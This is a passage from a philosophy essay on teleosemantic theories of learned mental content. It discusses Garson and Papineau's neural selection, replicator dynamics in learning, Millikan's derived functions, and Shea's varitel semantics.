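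This disagreement affects how much the theory can explain. A second rat might also learn to eat red things, but with an S1 that grew stronger with reward and never had a rival. The two rats would behave identically, and for much the same reason. But only the first rat's synapse would have acquired a function by outlasting another, and it would be strange if this affected what the rats represent. Garson and Papineau could say that the second rat's synapse inherits its function from an evolved learning mechanism, as they do for the dog that learns to expect food after a bell. A learned state could then get its content through selection within a lifetime, but it could also get the same content without it.

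### Learning and the replicator equation

Even if the second rat's synapses never competed, its behaviours may have done, since the more often it does one thing, the less often it does others. There is a precise mathematical parallel between this sort of competition and evolution. Evolutionary game theorists use the replicator equation to describe how the share of a population that follows a given strategy changes over time:

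*rate of change of x = x(f − average f)*

Here *x* is the strategy's share of the population and *f* is its fitness. A strategy's share grows if its fitness is above the population average and shrinks if it is below.

Cross's learning rule describes a single learner choosing between actions. In the version given in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), each action brings a payoff between 0 and 1. After choosing an action with probability *p* and receiving payoff *u*, the learner raises that probability by *u*(1 − *p*). It lowers the probability of each other action by *u* times that action's current probability. (The full rule multiplies each change by a step size, which is 1 here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

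Suppose that the rat eats a red thing with probability *p* and a blue thing with probability 1 − *p*, and that the payoffs are *u* for red and *v* for blue. The expected change in *p* is then:

*p × u(1 − p) − (1 − p) × vp = p(u − average payoff)*

where the average payoff is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*. This has the same form as the replicator equation, with probability in place of population share and payoff in place of fitness.

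For example, let *p* be 0.5, and let the payoffs be 0.8 for red and 0.2 for blue. If the rat eats something red, *p* rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it eats something blue, *p* falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each happens half the time, so the expected change in *p* is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. The formula gives the same result, since the average payoff is 0.5 and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15.

In this example blue things have some value, and each time the rat eats one it becomes more likely to eat another. But on average the rat becomes less likely to eat blue things, because red things have more value. Garson thought Papineau's early account lacked this comparison with rivals.

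A single step depends heavily on chance, since the rat's *p* will move to either 0.9 or 0.4. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) includes a version for two-player games, in which the learner's path approaches that of the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero.

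The parallel is exact, but it doesn't show that learning creates functions, because the replicator equation also describes processes that clearly don't. If a beach has a great many hard and soft rocks, and each kind wears away at its own constant rate, the share of hard rocks among those that remain will follow the equation, with "fitness" equal to minus the rate of erosion. Yet no rock has copied itself or affected any other. The equation also covers Bayesian updating, in which hypotheses become more probable by fitting the evidence, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) explains. The mathematics does support Garson's view that survival and copying can produce the same pattern of change, but he needs a further argument to show that this pattern creates functions in synapses and not in rocks.

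### Whether selection requires copying

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, uses rocks on a beach to argue that survival is not enough for selection. She adapts a definition by David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn, in which selection consists of repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, and the interaction causes some variants to leave more copies than others. Waves destroy soft rocks sooner than hard ones, but this "one-shot" sorting produces no lineage, and nobody thinks a rock's hardness is *for* resisting the waves. Kingsbury thinks it would make sense to say that hardness is for resisting the waves if rocks had offspring that inherited it. Reproduction is a familiar requirement in biology, and it is the first condition in Mark Ridley's textbook account of natural selection, which Godfrey-Smith (2007) quotes in *Conditions for Evolution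 by Natural Selection*.

Kingsbury requires only that a copy shares some properties with the original, that the original helped to cause it, and that it would have lacked some of those properties if the original had lacked them. She thinks a pigeon's pecks at a button might count as copies of earlier pecks when pecking brings food. They might count even if they all come from a lasting state inside the pigeon and not from one another, because a mother's heart doesn't directly cause her child's heart either, and hearts are the standard example of things with selected functions.

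Other kinds of trial and error fit Kingsbury's definition less well. She imagines spending several years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. Making the soil more acidic helps a little, so she revises her hypothesis and also adds nutrients. This works, so she stops experimenting and believes the revised hypothesis. The most successful hypothesis therefore has no descendants, because it never needed revising, while the less successful one before it has a descendant. Kingsbury treats this as a difficulty for the claim that learning is selection. The example seems to me at least as good a reason to doubt that selection requires copying, since the best hypothesis clearly beat its rivals by surviving.

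Garson and Papineau reject the copying requirement as arbitrary. They could have tried to meet it by arguing that synapses do reproduce, since a successful synapse may bring its neuron the nutrients to form new synapses. But they compare this to a woman whose first child brings her so much joy that she decides to have another. The first child helps to cause the second but is not its parent. There is also no reason to expect the new synapses to resemble the winning synapse more than the losing one.

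Some of Kingsbury's objections remain even if selection does not require copying. A person can learn that Paris is the capital of France by reading it in a book, without ever having considered another answer. No answers competed, so none outlasted another. Selection might instead give us the concepts from which we build beliefs, but Kingsbury points out that a whole does not get a function just because its parts have functions. If parts from several broken devices happened to fall together into something that opened cans, opening cans would not be its function. She allows that beliefs might get their contents from their concepts without having functions of their own. Selection could then contribute indirectly to the belief about Paris, but learning that belief would still not be a case of selection.

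### Rocks that wear each other down

Garson and Papineau have two replies to the rock example. The first is that rocks scattered on a beach are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander suggested a more difficult case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together, so the harder rocks help wear down the softer ones.

Garson answers with John Matthewson's idea of linkage, which is the number of pairs of members in a group that affect each other's survival, divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 18 touching pairs out of a possible 45, which gives a linkage of 0.4. The synapses on a newborn rat's muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, because the success of any one means the failure of all the others. Garson suggests we could count a group as a population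 only if its linkage is above some threshold, such as 0.5, though he admits any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Alternatively, we could say that groups with low linkage are populations only to a small degree.

But this doesn't work for smaller piles. Two rocks that rub together form the only possible pair, so their linkage is 1, the same as that of the rat's two synapses.

The second reply is that natural selection is often cumulative, with each adaptation building on earlier ones, while the surviving rocks do not develop further. Neural selection can be cumulative too. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a site in the brain can grow new branches, which may then compete for other sites. Requiring cumulative selection would exclude the two rocks, but it would also exclude the synapses on the rat's muscle fibres, because the winning neuron there does not usually form new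 connections afterwards. Garson and Papineau want those synapses to have functions, so they do not require cumulative selection and are left with the first reply, which does not exclude the two rocks.

A better answer would be to require competition for something that only one rival can have. A synapse can keep its place on the muscle fibre only if the others lose theirs, whereas a hard rock would last just as long if the soft one weren't there. In 2012 Garson treated this kind of competition as typical of neural selection but not strictly necessary, so he would have to change his theory to require it.

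Even if a few rocks had functions, they would not represent anything, because a representation also needs a consumer that uses it to guide behaviour, and nothing uses a rock's hardness in this way. The rocks are therefore a more serious problem for Garson's theory of function than for the account of content that he and Papineau build on it.

### Whether a single synapse can represent food

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the activity of one synapse could represent anything as distant as food. The receiving neuron can respond to the amount of chemical signal that reaches it, but it has almost no access to anything beyond nearby neurons. Cao also thinks a signal carries meaning only if its receiver can use it to gain rewards and has some flexibility in how it responds. A rat clearly meets these conditions, but a single neuron hardly does. She therefore prefers to attribute content to very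 large groups of neurons or to the whole animal.

Garson and Papineau reply that Cao has no good reason to assume that a signal must be about its nearest normal cause. On their account, the content depends on what the consumer needs to do its job. The consumer in the rat is the motor routine for feeding, which succeeds only if something edible is in front of the rat.

This shows that S1 could represent food even though several steps separate the food from the synapse. But this argument depends on treating the whole feeding routine as the consumer, and Cao could say that the consumer of S1's signal is just the next neuron, NT. NT can respond to S1 in the normal way whether or not food is there. Philosophers also dispute her more general claim. *What Kind of Information is Brain Information?* (2017) argues that it is an oversimplification to find meaning only in large-scale brain activity and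 mere statistical information in small-scale activity.

Garson and Papineau could concede a lot to Cao without giving up their main idea. They already allow long pathways and groups of synapses to be representations, so they could say that the whole pathway from the rat's eyes to its feeding movements represents food. Competition between S1 and S2 would still explain why the rat has that pathway, even if neither synapse represented anything by itself.

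## Learned functions inherited from evolved mechanisms

When a dog learns to expect food after a bell, no reward or other consequence selects the new connection in its brain. Garson and Papineau therefore explain what the connection represents with an idea from Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Millikan argued that natural selection can give a mechanism a general function, and that the mechanism can then give more specific functions to the things it makes. A new brain state could therefore have a function as soon as it formed, even if nothing like it had existed before.

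### The chameleon and its background

In the short definition that Millikan published in 1989, an item can get a function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did something, and exist because they did it. This gives it a direct function, like that of a heart. Or it may be the product of a mechanism that normally achieves some result by making items of this sort. If achieving that result is a function of the mechanism, the product has it as a derived function. (The copying behind direct functions need not involve genes. Millikan, in *The Language–Thought Partnership*, complains that readers took her to trace every function to genetic selection.)

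Some direct functions are relational, which means that the item has the function of making one thing stand in a certain relation to another. Millikan's main example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. It does not have the function of turning the skin brown, or any other particular colour. It helped the chameleon's ancestors by making their skin match whatever they were sitting on, so its function is to produce a match. (Roloff points out that real chameleons may change colour partly or entirely to signal to one another, but this doesn't affect the logic of the example.)

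A chameleon might sit on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors met. Its skin will match only if it turns that shade, so for the moment the mechanism has the function of turning it yellow. Millikan calls this an adapted function. It follows from the relational function together with the present background, and it ends when the chameleon moves to a brown branch. Many earlier chameleons survived because their skin matched what was under them, and this chameleon's mechanism is doing the same, although none of them survived by turning this shade of yellow.

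The yellow pattern gets its function from the mechanism that made it, since there were no earlier patterns of the same colour to get it from. The mechanism hides the chameleon from predators by changing the colour of its skin, so the pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon against this yellow background. But Roloff explains that a product inherits only the functions its producer performs by making it. A duck's feathers keep the duck warm and afloat, but they don't do one by doing the other. If a mechanism had two independent functions like these, and made something that served only one of them, the product would not inherit the other.

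### A dance that no bee has danced before

A chameleon's colour has a function, but nothing uses it as a guide to what the chameleon is sitting on, so it does not represent the background. A honeybee's dance, however, guides other bees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive at an angle that corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and workers that watch her fly in that direction.

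Suppose a bee finds a new flower patch 40 degrees to the right of the sun, and no bee in her lineage has ever danced at the corresponding angle. Her dance-making mechanism has the relational function of producing a dance that corresponds to the direction of the nectar. Given the patch's location, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing this particular dance. Such mechanisms helped earlier bees because the dances sent other workers to nectar. This dance therefore has the derived function of sending workers 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

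The worker bees will find nectar the way their ancestors did only if there is some in that direction. By the reasoning Papineau applied to the frog, the dance therefore represents that nectar is there. A single rule covers all the dances, so a dance at a slightly different angle represents nectar in a slightly different direction.

In *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan compares relational functions to the work of an adding machine. The machine may return 237 one time and 257,000 the next, but its function is the same each time, to give the sum of the numbers entered. There is a right answer even for numbers nobody has entered before. Millikan makes an exception for a machine that looks up every answer in a stored list, because no general principle would explain how it gets them right.

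### From dances to learning

Millikan thinks that learning mechanisms also have relational functions. Young sea otters, for example, learn what to eat from their mothers, through a mechanism whose function is to make them eat whatever their mothers eat. If an otter's mother eats sea urchins, the mechanism has the adapted function of putting the otter into a state that leads it to eat sea urchins, and this state inherits the function of getting the otter to collect and eat them. An otter whose mother eats abalones has the same evolved mechanism but ends up in a state with a different function.

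Garson and Papineau suppose that classical conditioning has the function of forming connections that will represent whatever regularities occur in an animal's surroundings. This description relies on the idea of representation, which a teleosemantic theory has to explain, but we can describe the mechanism without it. When one sort of event regularly comes before another, conditioning makes the animal prepare for the later event when the earlier one occurs.

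If food regularly follows a bell, conditioning has the adapted function of making the bell prepare the dog for food. The connection it creates inherits the function of preparing the dog for food whenever the bell rings. The dog salivates, which is useful preparation only if food is on its way, so the connection represents that food will follow the bell. If someone rings the bell without bringing food, the dog's expectation is false.

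The connection can have this function before it has benefited the dog. On Garson and Papineau's account, the rat's synapse acquired its function by outlasting a rival. The dog's connection needs neither a rival nor successes of its own, because its function depends on the successes of the dog's ancestors, whose conditioning mechanisms helped them prepare for what was about to happen.

### When the mechanism misfires

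However, inheritance seems to make mistakes impossible. Suppose there is nectar due south of the hive, but the bee mistakenly dances as if it were in the south-east. Because the nectar is in the south, her dance-making mechanism has the function of sending workers south. If the dance inherited this function and its content depended on nothing else, it would represent nectar in the south. It would then be true, and so would every other dance, however badly the bee performed it.

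Millikan can avoid this result because the dance also belongs to a long line of earlier dances. Workers have found nectar by flying in the direction that corresponds to the dance they see. Millikan concludes that every dance has the function of making workers fly in the direction that corresponds to its angle. This dance will send them south-east, so it falsely represents nectar as being in the south-east. Its two functions conflict, because the mechanism that produced it was supposed to send the workers south.

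Kingsbury (2006), in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, thinks that derived functions explain new beliefs "only part of the way", because we still need to know why a particular belief should go with a particular state of affairs. She imagines being the first person to believe that there is play-dough stuck to her computer mouse. This belief is related to her other beliefs about play-dough, computer mice and things being on other things, and the situation it represents is related in a corresponding way to other situations. According to Kingsbury, evolution favoured belief-forming mechanisms because beliefs corresponded to the world by a certain rule, and this rule also covers beliefs that nobody has had before. Differences between beliefs have to correspond systematically to differences between situations, as differences between bees' dances do, but a belief doesn't have to resemble what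 it is about.

A rule of this sort also explains how conditioning can lead to error. Suppose that, by coincidence, a church bell rings just before the dog's dinner on several days. Conditioning forms a connection as usual. Connections like this helped the dog's ancestors when the triggering event really did come before the event they prepared for. The dog's new connection therefore represents that food will follow the church bell, although there is no such regularity. The dog is in error even though nothing in it is broken. Roloff draws the same distinction with a coffee machine that has run out of coffee, which will fail to make any but is not faulty.

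A seizure might also make the same neurons fire together when there was neither a bell nor food. Millikan's theory can still allow the resulting connection to inherit a function, because it only requires that the connection came about in a way that approximates, "in some undefined degree", to the way conditioning worked when it succeeded in the past. Here the connection grew stronger because the neurons on either side of it fired together, as they do in normal conditioning, and only the cause of their firing was unusual. Roloff thinks Millikan needs this tolerance so that the theory can count deformed hearts as hearts and false beliefs as beliefs.

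It is unclear how far the tolerance extends. If a surgeon joined the neurons with a wire, the connection would presumably inherit nothing from conditioning, but we can imagine many cases between this one and the seizure. Millikan does not want a sharp boundary, because she thinks definitions should not be sharper than the divisions in nature. This seems reasonable for hearts, but for brain states it oddly implies that there will sometimes be no fact about whether a state represents anything.

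Some false beliefs might be useful. Kingsbury discusses the claim that women who have given birth remember the pain as less severe than it was. If this makes them more willing to have another child, natural selection could have favoured the tendency to misremember. The belief that childbirth is not very painful would then perform a function while being false. Kingsbury argues that the belief would affect the woman's decision in the same way however painful childbirth really is, so we can't work out its content from the conditions in which it has this effect. Its content depends on how it fits into a system of beliefs about pain and childbirth. On her view, Millikan's theory would face a problem only if some mechanism produced beliefs *because* they were false, and did so independently of the mechanisms that produce true ones.

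### Whether inherited functions multiply without limit

Millikan describes the functions that seem to come with each new background, dance or association as "fragments torn from the same old relational functions". In her view, they look new because the circumstances are new. She doesn't count them as extra functions, which would seem to multiply without end.

This reply depends on Millikan's principle that we should describe a trait's function in the most general way that explains how the trait does its work. She borrows an example from Sober, in which fruit flies live in great heat for many generations and evolve thicker skins. The thicker skins would also protect the flies from cold in the same way, by reducing the exchange of heat. Their function is therefore insulation, not just protection from heat. By the same principle, conditioning has one general function however many associations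 an animal learns.

Millikan argues that even reading, writing and arithmetic inherit their functions from evolved mechanisms. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had cited these skills as important uses of the brain that evolution did not design it for. Millikan replies that people acquire them through general learning mechanisms, so reading is like a chameleon's turning green on one occasion and brown on another.

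The principle keeps the list of basic functions short, but it cannot determine what a particular state represents. The dog's connection has the same function as every other product of conditioning under the general description. We have to appeal to the dog's own experience to say that this connection is about bells and food. Millikan therefore needs the specific descriptions as well, even if they don't add to the number of functions.

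Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, wants a theory of function with a single clause, and objects that nothing unites Millikan's two kinds of function, because direct functions come from a history of selection and derived functions come from whatever produced the item. Roloff answers that both depend on the same history. On this account, when we attribute a derived function to the yellow skin, we describe what the selected mechanism is supposed to do on a yellow background. If Roloff is right, the function of the dog's connection is part of what conditioning evolved to do, described for an environment in which food follows bells, and it is no less a function than a heart's.

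A single state can also have several functions. Kingsbury takes up Papineau's example of the desire to eat something sweet, which has the functions of getting us to eat sweet things, getting sugar into the body, raising our metabolism and ultimately helping us to pass on our genes. Kingsbury picks out the desire's content by asking which mechanisms use it as a representation. The mechanisms that draw inferences and produce behaviour combine it with a belief about where the chocolate is, and lead us to open the drawer. The digestive system benefits from the sugar but doesn't use the desire. So the desire is for something sweet, and sugar-free sweets can satisfy it.

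Fodor suspected that this sort of answer is circular, because it relies on choosing the function to fit a content we already know. Kingsbury replies that knowing the content only helps us discover the function and does not determine it, just as watching what an organ does now may reveal what it is for without giving it that function. This reply removes the circularity, but it does not show why the mechanisms behind our behaviour have the function of getting sweet things rather than sugary ones, since sweetness and sugar nearly always came together for our ancestors.

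### Concepts of new things

The dog's neurons already represented bells and food before conditioning connected them, and Kingsbury already had the concepts of play-dough and a computer mouse. In both cases, only the combination of contents is new. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most concepts plausibly don't get their contents directly from natural selection, so a theory also has to explain how someone first gets a concept of play-dough.

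Garson doubts that derived functions can explain how people can think about things like communism. A bee can tell other bees about new locations by varying the angle and other features of her dance, but no variation would make the dance about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bees, whose dances are only about nectar. People may have a mechanism with the much more flexible function of producing a concept of whatever they have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism would have the adapted function of producing a concept of democracy, and that concept would have the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies.

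But the chameleon's mechanism gives a definite result because it has to match one thing, the colour underneath the animal. Someone who first hears about democracy also hears a voice and an unfamiliar word, and perhaps a story about ancient Athens. The general function does not yet explain why her new concept is about democracy rather than one of these other things. Roloff gives only a sketch here and refers readers to Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017) for a fuller account.

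In that book Millikan replaces concepts with what she calls unicepts. A unicept belongs to one person, and two people who both think about dogs may recognise them in quite different ways. In *Reply to Nick Shea*, Millikan objects that when philosophers talk about "the concept *dog*" they tie concepts to words. Garson and Papineau explain that each unicept comes with a unitracker to recognise its object, and that the unicept refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking. Evolution may have prepared us to track some things, such as individual people and biological species, through a process similar to imprinting. Millikan thinks we need trial and error for new things like traffic lights.

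A good tracker follows exactly one thing. We cannot test this directly, so Millikan proposes that we check whether our judgements contradict one another. If someone can recognise cotton candy by its look, its smell and the sign on the stall, what he learns about it in each of these ways should agree. The man who took cotton candy and fibreglass for the same stuff had a tracker that failed this test.

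This test only requires his brain to register that one judgement contradicts another, so he need not know in advance what his unicept refers to. But not every difference should count as a contradiction. Some dogs are brown and others are not, and this is no reason to split a tracker for dogs. The learner therefore has to expect in advance that samples of the same stuff will taste alike, but that members of the same species may differ in colour. Evolution may supply such expectations, or we may learn them from earlier successes and failures.

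Agreement is also imperfect evidence that a tracker is following only one thing. If the man never puts fibreglass in his mouth, he may never find a contradiction and so keep treating the two as the same stuff. Whether he is then mistaken about fibreglass depends on how his tracker got its function. If he formed it when he first saw cotton candy at a fair, it may have inherited the function of tracking cotton candy, as Roloff's account suggests, in which case he misrepresents the fibreglass. But if a tracker gets its function only by passing the test, nothing has established that his follows cotton candy in particular, and he would be confused about two substances rather than wrong about one of them.

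Millikan can say that evolution gave the whole system the function of producing trackers that each follow one thing. That makes the man's tracker defective on either view, but it does not settle which substance the tracker should have followed. The obvious way to settle this is by his first encounter at the fair, but if he had come across both substances on the same day, the system's evolved function would give no reason to favour cotton candy over fibreglass.

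## Shea: outcomes stabilised by evolution, feedback or survival

Nicholas Shea thinks that inheritance from evolved mechanisms explains only some learned content. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he agrees with Millikan that a learning mechanism can pass on a quite specific function to the states it produces. Infants look at faces more than at other things, and may learn to recognise particular people even without reward. An infant who has learned her aunt's face has a new state with the function of tracking her aunt, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to track individuals by their faces. Classical conditioning is much more general. Shea describes its evolved function as tracking something useful that correlates with a pattern in what the animal senses, which leaves the function of any particular association highly indeterminate.

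Shea gets the missing detail from the consequences of the animal's actions. If acting on an association brings food, and the food makes the animal more likely to act that way again, then a specific outcome, getting food, explains why the behaviour continues. He calls his theory "varitel semantics" because both the functions and the relations that fix content vary from case to case. He applies it to states like those that guide a reaching hand, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experiences as harder cases.

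### Robust and stabilised outcomes

A squirrel raiding a bird feeder may lose its balance, recover, and get past a collar meant to keep squirrels out. It reaches the nuts from many starting points and despite many obstacles, so Shea calls this outcome robust. An outcome F is a *robust outcome function* of a system S if and only if:

1. several different inputs can lead S to produce F; and
2. S succeeds in producing F under various external conditions that could affect its success.

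Two inputs count as different only if the system does more than generalise from one to the other. A mechanism that responds to 20°C will probably also respond to 19.5°C, and Shea treats these as one input. An increase in light counts as a second input if the mechanism responds to that too. A ball that shook constantly would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many positions, but it would not satisfy the definition, because it would shake the same way whatever its surroundings.

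Human reaching is a good example of robustness. If experimenters secretly move a target during a person's quick eye movement, the person's hand still reaches it. People wearing goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees at first miss by nearly that much, but after repeated attempts they hit the target again. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction. People with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach in progress but do not adapt to the goggles, so correcting a movement and learning from past movements seem to depend on different mechanisms.

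The second half of Shea's theory explains why a system produces an outcome at all. He thinks Wright's appeal to a thing's past effects covers too much, so he replaces it with a list. F is a *stabilised function* of S if and only if at least one of these processes has systematically stabilised it:

1. natural selection, if producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produced it;
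2. learning, if producing F contributed to S's disposition to produce it again; or
3. persistence, if S is an organism and producing F contributed directly to keeping S alive.

Shea uses "learning" to mean learning from feedback. A child may learn to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, and volunteers in an experiment may learn which key to press because pressing it earns them points worth money. The feedback can also be unpleasant. Rats made to swim in a tank learn to find a submerged platform, and reaching it becomes a stabilised function because *not* reaching it was unpleasant.

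Shea illustrates persistence with the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This takes it away from the chemical often enough to help it survive, so the bacterium is still there to tumble partly because of its earlier tumbles.

The word "directly" matters because every behaviour has a chain of effects. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help keep it alive. But moving its arm helps only by getting it the grape, so Shea counts getting the grape as the stabilised function.

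An outcome is a *task function* if it is robust and is either stabilised or the result of deliberate design. Shea includes design because people can build a machine to pursue an outcome that no feedback would stabilise. For example, an engineer could make a robot that finds its way to a power source from anywhere in a building and then uses the energy to blow itself up. But design cannot explain where content originally comes from, because the engineer's intentions already have content, so Shea acknowledges designed functions but mostly leaves them aside.

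### Relations that a system can exploit

A system can perform a task function without representing anything. Animals, for example, have several backup mechanisms that ensure the traits needed to be male develop together. These mechanisms make the outcome robust without representing it. Representation requires internal states that bear useful relations to the world, and processing that exploits those relations.

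One such relation is correlation. A state R carries information about a condition C if the presence of R changes the probability of C:

*P(C | R) ≠ P(C)*

This is much weaker than Dretske's requirement that the probability of C given R be one. A few stray viceroys would make the bird's internal state a less reliable sign of monarchs, but the state would still raise the probability that a monarch was there. But Shea also requires that R change the probability in the same direction, and for a single reason, throughout the region where the system relies on it. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of dangerous bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, of a natural toxin in leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would escape the toxin only by accident.

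The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between things in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is at a particular location, and cells for nearby locations tend to activate one another. If the rat uses this pattern of activation to work out routes, co-activation represents closeness in space. Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a rat might use its place cells differently, such as to keep a list of pairs of locations it has moved between. Shea agrees that co-activation would not represent closeness in that case, because the rat's brain would not be using it that way.

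Any state correlates with many conditions. Shea identifies its content by asking which correlation helps to explain how the system achieved its task functions. The explanation must not rely on a further correlation. For example, the firing of certain cells in a frog's visual system correlates with small black things and with nutritious flying objects. The correlation with small black things helps to explain how frogs survived only if we add that small black things near frogs are usually food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so Shea takes it to give the content.

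Papineau reached a similar answer, but Shea does not need to identify a mechanism that acts as the consumer. This helps in cases like the rat's synapse, where Cao could dispute which mechanism is the consumer.

### A machine that finds its charger

Shea's main toy example is a machine that moves back and forth along a line. Suppose the line is a metre long and there is a power source at the 50 cm mark. The machine has four internal states. The first, *r*, rises and falls with the machine's position, and the second, *t*, sets where it will stop. The third, *δ*, is the difference *t* − *r*. The fourth, *a*, drives the wheels at a speed that depends on *δ*. The machine therefore slows as *r* approaches *t* and stops when they are equal.

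At first, *t* resets at random from time to time. If it resets to 80, the machine goes to the 80 cm mark, where there is nothing. Eventually *t* resets to 50, and the machine goes to the 50 cm mark, where it recharges at the power source. Recharging fixes *t* at its current value. From then on, the machine returns to the 50 cm mark wherever it starts, even if someone briefly blocks its way or pushes it along the line.

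Reaching the power source is now a task function. The outcome is robust, and it is stabilised because reaching the power source is what fixed the machine's disposition to go there. Suppose that the machine starts at the 20 cm mark and that its speed, in centimetres per second, is half of *δ*. Its states then have these contents:

| State | Value | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 20 | the machine is at the 20 cm mark |
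| *t* | 50 | a power source is at the 50 cm mark |
| *δ* | 30 | a power source is 30 cm ahead |
| *a* | 15 | move forward at 15 cm per second |

The first three contents are true or false, while the fourth is an instruction that the machine may or may not carry out. Together they explain how the machine gets to the power source. It can subtract its own position from the power source's, and the result determines how fast it should go.

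The contents also explain the machine's failures. Suppose a fault makes *r* ten units too high. The machine will stop at the 40 cm mark, where *r* is 50, because *r* misrepresents the machine's position. If someone instead moves the power source to the 70 cm mark, the machine will stop at 50 cm as usual and find nothing there, because *t* is false even though *r* is correct.

Other correlations explain the machine's success less directly. If a lamp stands at one end of the line, *r* will also correlate with the brightness of the light. But brightness matters to recharging only because it varies with position, so *r* represents position. Shea accepts that this method leaves the content of *t* indeterminate between a power source and a place worth reaching, because the machine cannot distinguish them.

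Shea also describes a simpler version without random resets, in which the machine goes to the power source from the start and recharging keeps it running. He says reaching the power source is a task function in this version too, because it helps the machine persist. But his definition limits persistence to organisms, so the version with feedback illustrates his theory better.

### Why evolved and learned functions belong together

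Three separate processes can stabilise a function. Shea treats the results as a single category because, he argues, three features tend to occur together in nature: organisms produce certain outcomes robustly, some process has stabilised those outcomes, and the organisms produce them through internal states that bear exploitable relations to their surroundings. He calls this combination a natural cluster.

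The features go together because stabilising processes favour robustness. An animal that can get food in many conditions is more likely to survive than one that can get it in only a few. Learning adds new ways to get it. Internal states that track varied conditions are one effective way to cope with them. Shea gives the example of a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. Natural selection favoured this ability in its ancestors, the bird has learned from finding food before, and that food has helped to keep it alive. Any one of these histories is enough to make finding the food a stabilised function.

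An outcome can also have one of these histories without the others. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, even though this doesn't help it survive or reproduce. Shea says that pressing the lever still gains a task function through learning. He thinks representational explanations are most useful where all three histories are present and support the same outcome, but he treats content in the less typical cases as genuine.

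Shea holds that a state has its content because it helps explain how an outcome became robust and stable, whether that content was learned or evolved. He therefore rejects Dretske's claim that evolved content cannot explain behaviour. He regards Dretske's account of learning as one application of a more general principle, which also covers systems with many interacting states, and correlations that develop only during learning.

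This does not quite answer the argument that Dretske took from Sober, who denied that selection explains why a particular moth is wired as it is. But Shea's definitions allow S to be a whole lineage as well as an individual. Evolved content can then explain how moths, as a lineage, came to escape from bats reliably, which even Sober could accept. Learned content can explain how one bird came to avoid monarchs. This difference between explaining a lineage and explaining an individual doesn't require two kinds of content.

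### A very modern history

Godfrey-Smith argued for a "modern history" theory, in which a trait's function depends on why selection maintained it in recent generations, not on why it first evolved. Shea calls his own a "very modern history" theory because it also counts what has happened within a single organism's life. The child's clapping gains the function of making a parent smile as soon as smiles have reinforced it, regardless of how clapping or learning evolved. Even a creature with no ancestors could acquire functions after existing for a short time.

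Shea's account also gives a simple answer to the problem of the rat whose synapse grew stronger with reward but never had a rival. Eating red things brought the rat food, which made it more likely to eat them again. Getting food is therefore a stabilised function for a rat, whether or not its synapses competed.

Shea requires some history, however recent, because he thinks theories like Nanay's face two problems. The first is that almost any behaviour would contribute to an organism's fitness in some circumstances, so a theory based on what *would* contribute must specify which circumstances matter. The second is that a future benefit cannot explain why an animal is doing something now, as a past benefit can. Shea's theory also relies on robustness and exploitable relations, which do not depend on history, so Sánchez calls it a hybrid in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*.

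### Success and failure in cognitive science

Shea's cluster matters only if scientists use representations mainly to explain success and failure. Rupert (2021), in a symposium paper also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, denies that they do. He thinks cognitive science explains why behaviour departs from what we would expect if nothing interesting were going on. For example, when people read a page and later answer questions about it, their answers correlate with the text. Scientists want to know what produces that correlation, whether or not anyone passes the test. Rupert also lists behaviour that seems to be neither a success nor a failure, such as doodling on a notebook or refusing to eat fudge shaped like faeces.

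Shea replies that he doesn't use "success" to mean a good result. Accurate representations may help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. He adds that many of Rupert's cases involve failures caused by misrepresentation. People with delusions, for example, have trouble partly because they are so wrong about the world.

The fudge example may fit Shea's theory too. If natural selection favoured disgust because it kept people away from sources of disease, then the person's disgust misrepresents the fudge. Doodling is harder to fit, because it is unclear what outcome any process has stabilised. Shea can still allow that doodling involves representations, since he offers only sufficient conditions for content and accepts that there may be others. But his theory explains less of human psychology each time he has to do this.

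Rupert also doubts that brains perform well-defined functions outside simple processes such as comparing the images from the two eyes. He thinks that in more complex behaviour, shifting networks carry out many overlapping operations that interfere with one another. He still finds it plausible that the history of how a behaviour was stabilised could fix content roughly as Shea describes, but he doubts whether that history can assign a definite job to each state involved. Shea's theory has a good chance of assigning such jobs in the case of reaching with a hand, where we know the outcome and much of the mechanism. So far there is less reason to expect it to work for a person answering questions about a text.

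The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that Shea finds representations in systems too simple to have them. Krakauer thinks representation requires at least a model that an animal can use independently of what it is currently sensing, as a rat might when it plans a route before setting off. Shea answers that simpler systems contain the same ingredients, even where we can explain their behaviour without mentioning content. Similarly, we can explain why a dark forest has more dark moths by saying that birds eat the pale ones, without mentioning natural selection, even though natural selection is taking place.

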